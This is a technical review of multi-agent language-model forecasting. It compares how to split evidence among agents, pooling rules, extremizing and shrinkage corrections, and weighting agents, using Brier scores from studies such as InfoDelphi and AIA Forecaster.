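One question was whether Elon Musk would post at least 500 tweets in a week of November 2025. One agent had read a study that counted more than 100 interactions a day. It multiplied that by seven and gave a probability of 0.62, while the other two gave 0.12 and 0.08. They pointed out that the study was old and that interactions included replies and retweets, and the first agent dropped to 0.18. But the other two rose to 0.18 and 0.31. The answer was no, so the exchange helped overall by lowering the mean from 0.27 to 0.22, but it made two good forecasts worse.

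### Why different evidence should help

Li and colleagues divide an agent's error into a public part, which comes from the pool and is the same for everyone, and a private part, which comes from the agent's own documents. If the public part has weight w, the correlation between two agents' errors is

$$r=\frac{w^2\sigma_{\text{pub}}^2}{w^2\sigma_{\text{pub}}^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_{\text{priv}}^2}$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of the two parts. If the variances are equal and w is 0.5, r is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and three agents count as 1.5 independent ones. If all the evidence is public, w and r are both 1 and the panel counts as one agent.

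The formula assumes that the two parts add up in fixed proportions, that private errors have the same variance for every agent, and that private errors are independent of the public error and of one another. The independence assumption is the most doubtful, because documents about one event often repeat each other and copies of one model may misread different documents in the same way. If the agents' private errors have a correlation of 0.5, r in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

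If half of 20 documents go in the pool, each agent reads ten from the pool and only three or four of its own. The pool then supplies about three quarters of its reading, so an even split also doesn't make w equal to 0.5. Li and colleagues use a simple model in which each document adds an independent error with variance s² and agents average what they read. In that model, r is 0.75 and three agents count as only 1.2 independent agents.

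In the same model, the split panel's mean forecast has an error variance of s²/16. If all three agents read the same 13 or 14 documents instead, the variance would be about s²/13.3, so splitting is better when each agent can read only that many. If every agent read all 20, the variance would fall to s²/20, even though the agents' errors would be perfectly correlated. The split panel does worse than this because its average gives each pool document three times as much weight as each private one.

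Twenty documents fit easily into a modern model's prompt, so length is no reason to split them among agents. Any benefit from splitting must come from how language models read. For example, a vivid document may mislead every agent that sees it alongside the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened in the Sabrina Carpenter case, where all the agents with the full set relied on the interview.

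### Results on two sets of questions

Li and colleagues tested the system on PolyGym, their set of 250 Polymarket questions that resolved between September and December 2025, and on 231 yes/no questions from the FutureX benchmark that resolved in the first half of 2026. They collected the documents in advance and screened them for leaks, so every method drew on the same material. The table shows Brier scores before recalibration.

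| Method | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| InfoDelphi | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Debate: identical evidence, agents see reasons and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Identical evidence, agents see reasons but not probabilities | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Stating the base rate every time | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

Debate was the strongest of nine baselines, which included single agents and panels of up to 11. None of the nine beat a constant forecast of the base rate on either set. That comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows the exact share of yes answers beforehand, but it means that InfoDelphi outperformed only weak baselines.

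The reported improvements of 13% and 18% over the best baseline are also overstated, because they come from comparing InfoDelphi's recalibrated forecasts with debate's unrecalibrated ones. When both are recalibrated the same way, InfoDelphi leads by 0.008 on PolyGym and 0.006 on FutureX, and neither lead is statistically significant.

InfoDelphi scored about the same on PolyGym with three different models. Its recalibrated score was 0.158 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.163 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.164 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the researchers ran the baselines only on GPT-5.4 mini, so these runs don't show whether splitting the evidence helps the other two models.

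### The split or the hidden numbers

Li and colleagues conclude that different evidence drives the gain, not deliberation alone. But in debate, unlike in InfoDelphi, agents both read identical documents and see one another's probabilities. The third row of the table separates the effects of these two differences, and the results are opposite on the two sets of questions. On PolyGym, hiding the probabilities accounts for 0.0166 of the 0.0168 gain over debate, and splitting the evidence adds only 0.0002. On FutureX, hiding the probabilities accounts for 0.0007, and splitting the evidence adds a statistically significant 0.0214.

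These results may conflict less than they seem to, because both changes could help moderately on both sets. In the main PolyGym comparison between InfoDelphi and debate, the 95% interval was about 0.035 wide. If the comparison that isolates the split is about as noisy, splitting could still have a benefit of 0.01 or more on PolyGym. The FutureX results are noisier still, so hiding numbers could have a similar benefit there.

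The comparison still lacks a panel with split evidence that exchanges both reasons and probabilities. The closest test showed split-evidence agents one another's probabilities and the panel's mean, but no reasons. They scored 0.1687 on PolyGym, compared with 0.1698 for agents that exchanged nothing. Neither score differs significantly from InfoDelphi's 0.1647. Seeing one another's probabilities therefore did no visible harm when the agents had read different evidence, and InfoDelphi had most of its lead over debate before its agents communicated.

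The researchers also infer that agents need some private evidence, however little, but this argument has the same weakness. When they varied the share of documents in the pool, they found no significant difference in accuracy between 30%, 50% and 70%, but a sharp drop at 100%. However, the agents at 100% also saw one another's probabilities, and the drop on PolyGym almost disappears when those are hidden.

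The herding measurements are also ambiguous. When agents debated identical evidence, their disagreement fell by about three quarters. InfoDelphi's agents converged far less, and their final forecasts were just as extreme. The debating agents had the same documents and could also see each other's numbers, so either could have caused the herding.

The source of the initial disagreement may also matter, because agents have something to discuss when they disagree about documents but not when they disagree at random. Both kinds of panel started out disagreeing by similar amounts, which the formula doesn't predict, since it treats agents with identical evidence as perfectly correlated. Copies of one model with identical prompts disagree because they choose words partly at random. InfoDelphi's agents kept 72% of their initial disagreement when the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero,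 so most of it came from what they had read.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) provides separate evidence that bare answers influence agents. It examined how models changed their answers to exam questions in debates. In 960 cases, a model kept its answer when asked to reflect but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only that answer. In 487 cases, a model adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the peer's reasoning. Hiding answers would remove the first kind of influence and leave the second, which can at least carry new information.

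Distributing facts made no clear difference in Schneider and Schramm's trial, but this is only weak evidence against splitting, because the facts may have been useless. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* reports that giving the models in mixed panels all the facts lowered their log loss by 0.038 compared with giving them none, with a standard error of 0.039, so the facts may have helped quite a lot or not at all.

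### Facts that stay with one agent

Splitting evidence among agents creates a risk that the one with the decisive document won't pass it on. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used 65 hidden-profile tasks to measure how bad this can get. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The facts they all know count against the right choice, a hill with a blocked footpath. One agent knows that a river has almost reached a bridge on the way to another option, and a second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge.

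Across 15 models, groups got 30.1% of such tasks right after discussion, while single agents with all the facts got 80.7% right. The researchers kept only tasks in which the common facts mislead, so this gap is closer to a worst case than a typical one. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups also choose correctly less often when each member has only some of the facts.

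The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent post everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was much less effective, with 46.7% accuracy on three tasks. A less demanding rule raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0%. It required each agent, for two rounds, to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

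InfoDelphi lies between voluntary sharing and full disclosure because it passes on only the documents that agents cite. A document stays private if its owner doesn't recognize that it matters. An agent that knows only about the high river might not mention it. Circulating every private document after the first forecasts would avoid this, and each agent would still form its first view from different evidence.

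The main drawback is that agents would have to read more. InfoDelphi's agents currently read about 17,700 tokens per question in total, compared with an estimated 22,000 for debate, because no agent starts with the full set of evidence. Circulating everything would narrow that gap. Larger panels would need such a rule even more. Discussion raised GPT-4.1 groups' accuracy on hidden-profile tasks by 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven.

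### Duplicate and misleading documents

Different documents can contain the same evidence. If three websites republish the same news agency story, three agents may cite three documents that all go back to one reporter. Dealing documents out by rank can make this more likely, because near-identical texts get similar search scores, end up next to each other in the ranking, and go to different agents. Grouping documents by original source before dealing them out would prevent this and show the designer how many independent sources there are.

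Documents from different sources can still mislead agents in the same way. Another PolyGym question was whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call. The company's materials used "Comparable Store Sales", which didn't count. All three agents had documents with the longer phrase. Their forecasts started between 0.94 and 0.96 and barely moved after the exchange, but the answer was no. Another agent, given only the question's rules and asked to check the others' evidence against those rules, might have helped more than another private document.

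When agents exchange reasons, false but persuasive evidence can also spread to all of them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date relayed on social media, than to a newer official statement. When evidence is divided among agents, the one holding the official statement may not cite it. Passing on whole documents, as InfoDelphi does, at least lets the others check who published a claim and when.

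Giving agents different documents can also help them detect a false one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) gave each agent a single document, some of which contained misinformation, and had the agents debate a summary of their answers. In one example, the system rejected a false date because it was inconsistent with the other evidence. Detecting false documents is easier for questions about established facts than for forecasts, where honest sources often disagree and no document yet contains the answer.

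### Letting each agent search for itself

A simpler way to give agents different evidence is to let each one run its own web searches. Nobody has to rank or distribute documents, and the agents don't have to communicate. Running several searches takes more resources than running one, but a system whose agents already search for themselves gets varied evidence without any extra searches.

In *AIA Forecaster*, each agent chooses its next query after reading the results of the last, so the agents' evidence can diverge widely. The developers call this both a bug and a feature, because an agent may find something the others missed or miss something they all found. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten separate runs of GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, two runs' forecasts typically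 differed by about 15 percentage points. Some of that difference came from the searches and some from randomness in the model's reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a case in which simple averaging diluted one run's useful reasoning. Five runs of the same system forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The runs made different searches, and their forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20. One run took into account that the site used static map images, which someone would have to redraw, and gave a probability of 0.28. The mean forecast was 0.57, and the correct answer was no. If the runs had exchanged reasons, the point about the maps might have changed the other forecasts.

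But an exchange doesn't always capture such insights. Murphy also tried a supervisor that read every run's reasoning, without the probabilities, and could search further. In preliminary tests the supervisor did worse than the mean, so hiding the numbers is not enough to make an exchange useful.

Not all of the variety between searches is valuable. When Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro keep a structured summary of the evidence as it searched, the typical standard deviation between runs on prediction-market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030, yet the mean of five runs became more accurate, so much of the lost disagreement was probably noise. Separate searches can also lead to the same mistake. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, search corrected forecasts on 41 questions and misled the models on 11. When box-office analysts had all overestimated a film's opening, searching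 returned their consensus.

A panel of different models can provide variety even when they all read the same evidence. In the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, every model read the same research for a question, so the useful differences between Grok and the other models came from the models themselves. Li and colleagues suggest combining different models with different evidence as future work.

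The PolyGym results don't show whether InfoDelphi is better than separate searches. Li and colleagues included a version of AIA Forecaster as a baseline, but all of its agents read the same fixed documents, which removed one of the original system's main sources of variety. This version scored 0.1897, worse than debate. A fair comparison would let three agents search separately, then give the documents they found to two other panels, one that splits the documents among its members and one whose members all read everything. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark that stores what each search provider returned for a question at a given time, could support a similar test in which some agents get one provider's results and the rest get another's.

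## Choosing a pooling rule and deciding how far to extremize

Once the agents have given their final forecasts, the designer has to choose which average to combine them with and whether to move the result away from the base rate or back towards it. When the agents are copies of one model, the choice of average usually changes the forecast little. The later adjustment can change it much more, and two prominent systems adjust in opposite directions.

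### Four kinds of average

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The log-odds mean converts each forecast to log-odds, averages those, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{logit}(p_i),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

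Suppose that five agents forecast 0.02, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The table shows what each rule makes of them.

| Rule | Pooled forecast | Squared error if yes | Squared error if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.574 | 0.181 | 0.329 |
| Median | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.683 | 0.100 | 0.467 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.492 | 0.258 | 0.242 |
| (Average member) | | 0.263 | 0.411 |

The outlier affects the log-odds mean most and has little influence on the median and the trimmed mean. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.02, the median and trimmed mean would stay the same and the mean would fall by only 0.004, but the log-odds mean would fall from 0.49 to 0.35. A single forecast of exactly 0 would bring the log-odds mean to 0, whatever the other agents forecast. Designers who average log-odds therefore need to limit extreme forecasts. In Murphy's system, agents can't submit anything below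 0.02 or above 0.98.

The best rule depends on why the fifth agent disagrees. If it has misread the question, the median is the safest choice. If it has found a report that the event has been cancelled, the log-odds mean makes the best use of that information. Under the Brier score, the simple mean of the probabilities never does worse than the members do on average, but the median can, and it does here if the event doesn't happen.

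Outliers seem to matter more among people than among runs of one model. On one set of ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports that the public's pooled forecasts scored 0.145 with the median and 0.159 with the mean, a large difference. Superforecasters' pooled forecasts scored 0.1110 and 0.1123. For ten runs of an AI agent on the same questions, the median, mean and trimmed mean scored within 0.0004 of one another. Murphy found a small advantage for the log-odds mean over the plain mean with up to five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

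### Why an average can be too cautious

If two agents both say 70%, all four rules give 70%, because no average can lie outside the range of the forecasts, but 70% may be too low. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If a coin drawn at random is flipped and lands heads, the chance that it is the two-headed one is 2/3. The best pooled forecast is also 2/3 if two forecasters saw the same flip, but it is 4/5 if each saw a different flip of that coin and both landed heads. The forecasters say 2/3 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which pooled forecast is right.

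The same reasoning applies to the two agents at 70%. Suppose the event's prior probability, before either agent saw any evidence, was 50%. Each agent's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%. If the agents read the same evidence, the combined probability is still 70%.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. With a prior of π, agent i's evidence contributes logit(p_i) − logit(π), and the general formula is

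$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat p)=\operatorname{logit}(\pi)+d\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[\operatorname{logit}(p_i)-\operatorname{logit}(\pi)\big]$$

The factor d sets how far the pooled forecast moves from the prior. A factor above 1 extremizes the average, and a factor below 1 shrinks it toward the prior. If all n agents have the same evidence, d should be 1, but if their evidence is independent, d should be n, which turns the average back into a sum.

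Most panels fall between these extremes. To find the right factor, write $\lambda_i$ for agent i's contribution and suppose that these contributions follow a normal distribution with variance v. For the agents to be calibrated, the average contribution has to be v/2 when the event happens and −v/2 when it doesn't. Suppose also that any two agents' contributions have correlation r for a given outcome. Averaging them keeps both averages where they were but reduces the variance to v(1 + (n−1)r)/n. The two bell curves then overlap less, so the same average contribution $\bar\lambda$ is stronger evidence. Comparing the heights of the curves at $\bar\lambda$ shows that the evidence is worth

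$$\bar\lambda\cdot\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

in log-odds. The right factor is therefore the effective number of forecasters, with one change: r is now the correlation between the agents' evidence, not between their errors. Error correlations also include the outcome that all the agents share, so using them here would make the factor too small.

| What three agents at 70% have read | r | Right factor | Pooled forecast |
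|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate evidence | 0 | 3 | 92.7% |
| Half of each agent's evidence is common to all | 0.5 | 1.5 | 78.1% |
| Three quarters is common to all | 0.75 | 1.2 | 73.4% |
| The same evidence | 1 | 1 | 70.0% |

The third row represents InfoDelphi's agents before they exchange anything, assuming for simplicity that every document carries equal weight. Even with the evidence deliberately split among them, the case for extremizing is modest.

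### What research on human forecasters adds

In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. One is that each forecaster allows for their own ignorance by forecasting closer to 50%, although the group knows more than any of its members. The other is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but two agents err by equal amounts in log-odds, one upwards and one downwards, and forecast 98.8% and 80.9%. Their mean is 90%, while their log-odds mean is 95%. Averaging log-odds therefore fixes the second problem in this case, but not the first, which affects every kind of average.

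*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* notes that even if every forecaster is calibrated, the average of their forecasts is too close to 50%. The usual remedy moves the average away from 50% by whatever amount worked on past data, which the paper criticizes as ad hoc and prone to overfitting. The paper instead models the evidence as a pool of tiny pieces, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if they add up to a positive number. Each forecaster sees the total of one part of the pool and gives the probability of the event based on that total.

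In this model, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence each forecaster has and how much of it they share. If two forecasters at 70% have each seen a separate 10% of the pool of evidence, the combined forecast should be 87%. If each has seen a separate 30%, it should be 92%, because less unseen evidence is left to overturn the conclusion. If both have seen the same 30%, it should stay at 70%. An organizer won't know either amount exactly, but can find out whether the forecasters read the same things.

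Extremizing has often helped with human forecasts. Mellers and colleagues found that it can improve pooled forecasts of international events. *AIA Forecaster* tested a range of factors on the superforecasters' median and found that 1.72 gave the best score. That value was chosen after the outcomes were known, so the result somewhat overstates the benefit, but it suggests that extremizing can improve the pooled forecasts of even very good forecasters.

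### Double counting after a discussion

Suppose the two agents at 70% had independent evidence, exchanged it, and each correctly moved to 84.5%. Both forecasts now contain both pieces of evidence, so the right factor is 1. An organizer who still uses a factor of 2 squares the odds a second time and gets 96.7%, as if there had been four independent pieces of evidence instead of two.

If the correct probability is 84.5%, double counting that pushes the forecast to 96.7% raises the expected Brier score by 0.015 and the expected log loss by 0.128. Nearly one in six such events doesn't happen, and a forecast of 96.7% is badly wrong on those. Failing to extremize, by reporting 70% when the agents' separate evidence supports 84.5%, raises the expected Brier score by 0.021 and the expected log loss by 0.057. Failing to extremize is therefore slightly worse under the Brier score, but double counting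 is more than twice as bad under log loss.

The right factor therefore depends on the feedback rule. If agents see nothing of one another's work, their separate evidence is a reason to extremize. If they exchange all of their documents and use them well, that reason disappears. If they exchange only numbers or summaries, the right factor falls somewhere in between. For example, if each of the two agents gives the other's evidence half weight, both move to 78.1% and the right factor is 1.33. The organizer can't observe how much weight the agents gave to what they read, so he or she has to estimate the factor from resolved questions, and estimate it again whenever the feedback rule changes. Similarly, a team whose members share what they know should need less extremizing than the same people working alone.

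A supervisor creates the same problem. In *AIA Forecaster*, the last step applies the same extremizing factor to the supervisor's forecast as to the mean of the ten agents' forecasts. If the factor were meant to make up for evidence being split among the agents, it would count that evidence twice whenever the supervisor's forecast replaced the mean. But *AIA Forecaster* says the factor is needed because the model itself is too cautious.

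### Fifty percent or the base rate

Many extremizing formulas leave out the prior, which amounts to setting it at 50% and can push a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two agents with independent evidence both forecast 40% on a question from the Polymarket set, where the base rate is 23.2%. Each has found evidence that the event is more likely than the base rate implies. With a factor of 2, extremizing around 50% lowers the pooled forecast to 31%, while extremizing around the base rate raises it to 60%.

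The second answer follows from the agents' evidence if they started from the base rate. An agent that instead starts at 50% and falls to 40% has found evidence against the event. Asking each agent to write down a base rate before its forecast shows the designer which case applies. Lichtendahl and colleagues, who call moves in the other direction antiextremizing, also argue for measuring both extremizing and antiextremizing from the base rate rather than from 50%.

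The choice of pivot also affects what counts as excessive caution. *AIA Forecaster* gives two examples of hedged forecasts. In one, the model estimated from history that a swimming world record had a better than 99% chance of surviving another week, but forecast 97% to allow for unlikely events. Stretching around 50% turns this into 99.8%, which seems reasonable. In the other, the model forecast a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, after finding that it had risen in about 61% of past months. Stretching around 50% turns this into 67%, even though the model had found no real reason to depart from the base rate. The index did rise, but it does in most months. Stretching around 61% would have left the forecast almost unchanged.

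Li and colleagues tested whether the pivot should follow the base rate. They weighted questions that resolved yes and no differently to imitate five base rates from 10% to 90%, and each time estimated the pivot from 30 outcomes. Their shrinkage step improved the Brier score at all five base rates on both sets of questions. This supports a movable pivot, but part of the gain came from giving the system information about how often the answer was yes. At a base rate of 70%, shrinkage improved the Polymarket score from 0.309 to 0.263, but always forecasting 70% would have scored 0.21.

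### AI systems that adjust in opposite directions

*AIA Forecaster* uses a method called Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecast p with a slope a and a shift b:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat p)=a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p)+b$$

A slope above 1 pushes forecasts away from a pivot, the forecast that stays unchanged, and a slope below 1 pulls them toward it. The pivot is 50% if there is no shift, and otherwise has log-odds of b/(1−a), where a is the slope and b is the shift. The developers show that Platt scaling without a shift, applied to the log-odds mean, is equivalent to extremizing around 50%. They set the slope at √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining experts' forecasts. Using a published value avoided fitting the slope to their own test questions. This slope turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%.

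InfoDelphi moves its forecasts the other way, shrinking the agents' mean towards 0.30:

$$\hat p=0.30+w(\bar p-0.30)$$

where w is 0.5 if the mean is above 0.30 and 0.8 if it is below. This turns 0.60 into 0.45 and 0.10 into 0.14. Li and colleagues chose an uneven rule because the model was overconfident mainly when it leaned towards yes. They took all three numbers from PolyGym itself, so the fairer test is FutureX, where they applied the numbers unchanged.

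So given the same pooled forecast of 0.60, one system would report 0.67 and the other 0.45. The table shows the effect of each correction and the results of a later test of the one that pushes forecasts away from 0.5. For that test, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which comes partly from the same lab as the first system, applied the slope of √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search.

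| Forecasts | Correction | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, ten runs of o3 | Outward, 1.73 | 0.1140 | 0.1085 |
| *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, GPT-5.1 | Outward, 1.73 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| Li and colleagues, PolyGym | Inward | 0.1647 | 0.1575 |
| Li and colleagues, FutureX | Inward | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |

The first row compares the plain mean with an extremized log-odds mean, so a little of the gain may come from changing the type of average. The developers also report 0.1076 for Platt scaling, but that score is for their complete system, so part of the improvement may come from the supervisor. Even the smaller gain of 0.0055 is more than three times the supervisor's 0.0015 gain over the mean.

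The outward correction made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse, although the questions came from a later period of the same benchmark. It also made the forecasts less consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. If a model assigns them 0.70 and 0.40, the sum is 1.10, and the correction raises it to 1.14. Across the test questions, the average squared gap between the sum and 1 rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

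For the inward correction, Platt scaling gives nearly the same result as the uneven rule. When Li and colleagues fitted a slope and a shift to the panel's forecasts, the slope was 0.56 on PolyGym and 0.38 on FutureX. The PolyGym fit turns 0.60 into 0.43 and 0.10 into 0.15. The fitted slopes and shifts imply a pivot, the forecast left unchanged, of 23.9% on PolyGym and 34.1% on FutureX. These are close to the base rates, the shares of questions that resolved yes, which were 23.2% and 35.5%. The fitting procedure doesn't require the pivot to equal the base rate, so this is good evidence for using the base rate when shrinking.

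The overconfidence that made it necessary to shrink these forecasts seems to come from the model, GPT-5.4 mini, or from how it handles this kind of question. Discussion can't be the main cause, because shrinking also helped when agents didn't discuss their forecasts. Li and colleagues applied the same correction to all nine methods they compared with InfoDelphi, and it helped every one on both sets of questions. On PolyGym, their version of AIA Forecaster, whose ten agents answer separately, improved from 0.190 to 0.165, and a single agent reasoning alone improved from 0.206 to 0.174.

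Some models may need no correction. Murphy found no statistically clear gain from Platt scaling on Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts. But early results on Kimi K2.5 showed small gains, which were about twice as large when the model couldn't see market prices. Murphy also tried pulling forecasts towards 50% when separate runs of the same agent disagreed more. The best strength for this pull was zero when Murphy tuned it on all questions but one and tested it on the one left out.

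### Two corrections in one number

A recalibration step can correct for evidence being split across the panel and for the agents' own overconfidence or underconfidence. Split evidence always calls for an extremizing factor of 1 or more. Miscalibration comes from the model, and it calls for a factor below 1 if the agents are overconfident or above 1 if they are underconfident.

Suppose each agent multiplies its evidence, in log-odds, by c, where c is above 1 for an overconfident agent and below 1 for a cautious one. If d is the right extremizing factor for agents that report their evidence accurately, the right factor for these agents is d/c. For example, suppose two agents have independent evidence that supports 70% each, but both double it and report 84.5%. Here d and c are both 2, so the right factor is 1, and the pooled forecast needs no adjustment even though each agent is overconfident.

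These two agents look just like the two that reached 84.5% by exchanging evidence. But if better training removed the model's overconfidence, these two would need a slope of 2, while the two that exchanged evidence would still need 1. A slope that works can therefore stop working when any one of the model, the evidence or the feedback rule changes.

To separate the two corrections, the designer can fit one slope to the agents' individual private forecasts and another to the average of those forecasts. The first slope estimates 1/c and the second estimates d/c, so dividing the second by the first estimates d. The result will be somewhat high because random errors make individual forecasts look overconfident, and averaging removes some of those errors. A third slope, fitted to the average after discussion, shows how much of their separate evidence the agents have already combined.

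Pooling partly separate evidence should offset some of the agents' overconfidence, and the corrections that Li and colleagues tested fit this account. On PolyGym, the same shrinkage improved a single agent's score by 0.033 but InfoDelphi's by only 0.007. However, InfoDelphi's agents were also instructed to stay near the base rate unless they had concrete evidence, which may explain some of the difference.

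Averaging forecasts can correct some mistakes about which events are more likely, but recalibrating them with Platt scaling can't, because it adjusts the probabilities without changing their order. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compared the two methods on forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4. One run had a Brier score of 0.146. Averaging three runs lowered the score to 0.143, while Platt scaling of one run lowered it much further, to 0.129. However, the chance that a question resolving yes had a higher forecast than one resolving no stayed at 72.3% with Platt scaling and rose to 73.6% with averaging. The two methods can be combined, and a panel with a poor Brier score may need either or both.

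*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also found that, in most of its 16 comparisons, even the best recalibrated single model was less accurate than the best weighted pair of models. The comparison slightly favors the pairs, because the researchers picked both winners by their scores on the test questions and there are usually more pairs than models to pick from.

### Fitting the slope

A designer with a few hundred resolved questions can estimate the slope instead of borrowing it:

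1. Set the pivot at the share of earlier questions of the same kind that resolved yes.
2. For each resolved question, compute the panel's log-odds mean, with limits on extreme forecasts, and subtract the log-odds of the pivot.
3. Multiply these differences by a trial slope, add the log-odds of the pivot back, convert the results to probabilities and compute the log loss.
4. Repeat with slopes from about 0.3 to 3, and keep the one with the lowest log loss.
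5. Compare that slope with a slope of 1 on questions that played no part in the fitting.

This procedure fits one number. Full Platt scaling also fits the shift, which helps if the agents lean towards yes or no but requires more data. More flexible methods can do worse. *AIA Forecaster* also tested isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. It scored worse than Platt scaling both when the developers fitted the two methods to the other questions in the same set (0.1097 versus 0.1071) and when they fitted them to an older set (0.1134 versus 0.1104).

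The fifth step needs care to keep the answers used for fitting separate from those used for testing. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) divided its questions into two random halves, fitted the slope and shift on each half, and applied them to the other, so every question was tested with a correction fitted without its answer. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) used a stricter rule that is closer to real use, fitting each correction only to outcomes that were already known when the forecast was due. With either rule, related questions should stay in the same set. In Murphy's test, 200 questions about data series produced 591 outcomes, because one question could resolve on several dates. Splitting those outcomes between the fitting and test sets will make the correction look better than it is.

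A hundred questions are enough to detect a large error but not a small one. Suppose a panel's pooled forecasts are all 20% or 80%, the pivot is 50%, and no correction is needed, so the true slope is 1. With 100 questions, the estimated slope has a 95% margin of error of about 0.35, which is usually enough to rule out slopes of 0.56 and 1.73. Reliably distinguishing a slope of 1.2 from 1 would take more than 600 questions.

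Small samples are a reason to move the estimated slope towards a safer value. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fitted one correction to all questions and one to each group of questions, then combined them. Each group's own fit received a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions in the group, and the overall fit received the rest. A designer with a single set of questions could use the same weights to pull the slope towards 1. With 50 resolved questions, an estimated slope of 1.8 would become 1.4.

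Each new model needs its own estimate of how far to extremize. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but lowered those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. A correction fitted to one of the untrained models could make a trained model's forecasts much worse.

When no questions have resolved yet, a slope close to 1 is the safest choice. If a pooled forecast of 80% is already right, the outward slope of 1.73 turns it into 92% and adds 0.014 to the expected Brier score. An inward slope of 0.56 around 50% turns it into 69% and adds 0.013. Either increase is larger than the 0.009 improvement that mixed panels gained from exchanging forecasts and reasons on Metaculus questions. A slope of 1.2, about the most that partly separate evidence could justify in the InfoDelphi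 example, adds less than 0.002 if it turns out to be wrong.

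## Weighting agents by track record or by their predictions of one another

The averages described so far weight every agent equally. A designer who knows that one agent forecasts better than another, or that two agents repeat each other's mistakes, can weight them differently. But it is hard to learn the right weights from the few questions that have resolved.

### When unequal weights help

Take two agents with root-mean-square errors a and b and, as before, a correlation of ρ between their errors. If the first agent has weight w and the second has weight 1−w, the squared error of the pooled forecast is lowest at

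$$w^*=\frac{b^2-\rho ab}{a^2+b^2-2\rho ab}$$

If two agents are equally accurate, equal weights are best whatever the correlation between their errors (ρ). If ρ is 0, an agent with half the Brier score of the other should get twice the weight. The better agent should get more weight when ρ is higher, as it typically is for yes/no questions. With Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.18 and a ρ of 0.8, the better agent's weight should be 0.72. The pooled forecast then scores 0.1449, compared with 0.1482 for equal weights and 0.15 for the better agent alone.

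If ρ is greater than a/b, which is 0.91 here, the weaker agent's best weight is negative. When the weaker agent's forecast is higher than the better agent's, the pooled forecast is then lower than the better agent's.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) derive the best weights for votes. If models make independent mistakes on yes/no questions, each model's weight should be the log-odds of its accuracy, which is 2.20 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one right 60% of the time. They simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, the best model 90.3% and the weighted vote 91.4%. Most of the benefit came from preventing the weak models from outvoting the strong one. If the panel consists of equally accurate copies, the best weights are equal.

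### Why estimated weights often lose

A designer has to estimate the weights, and using a weight w instead of the best weight w\* raises the pooled error by (w−w\*)²D, where D is the average squared difference between the two agents' forecasts. Estimating one weight from N resolved questions raises the expected error by about 1/N of the lowest achievable error, by a standard result for regression. In the example, that increase is 0.145/N. Equal weights raise the error by 0.0034, so the estimated weight does better on average only if N is greater than about 43.

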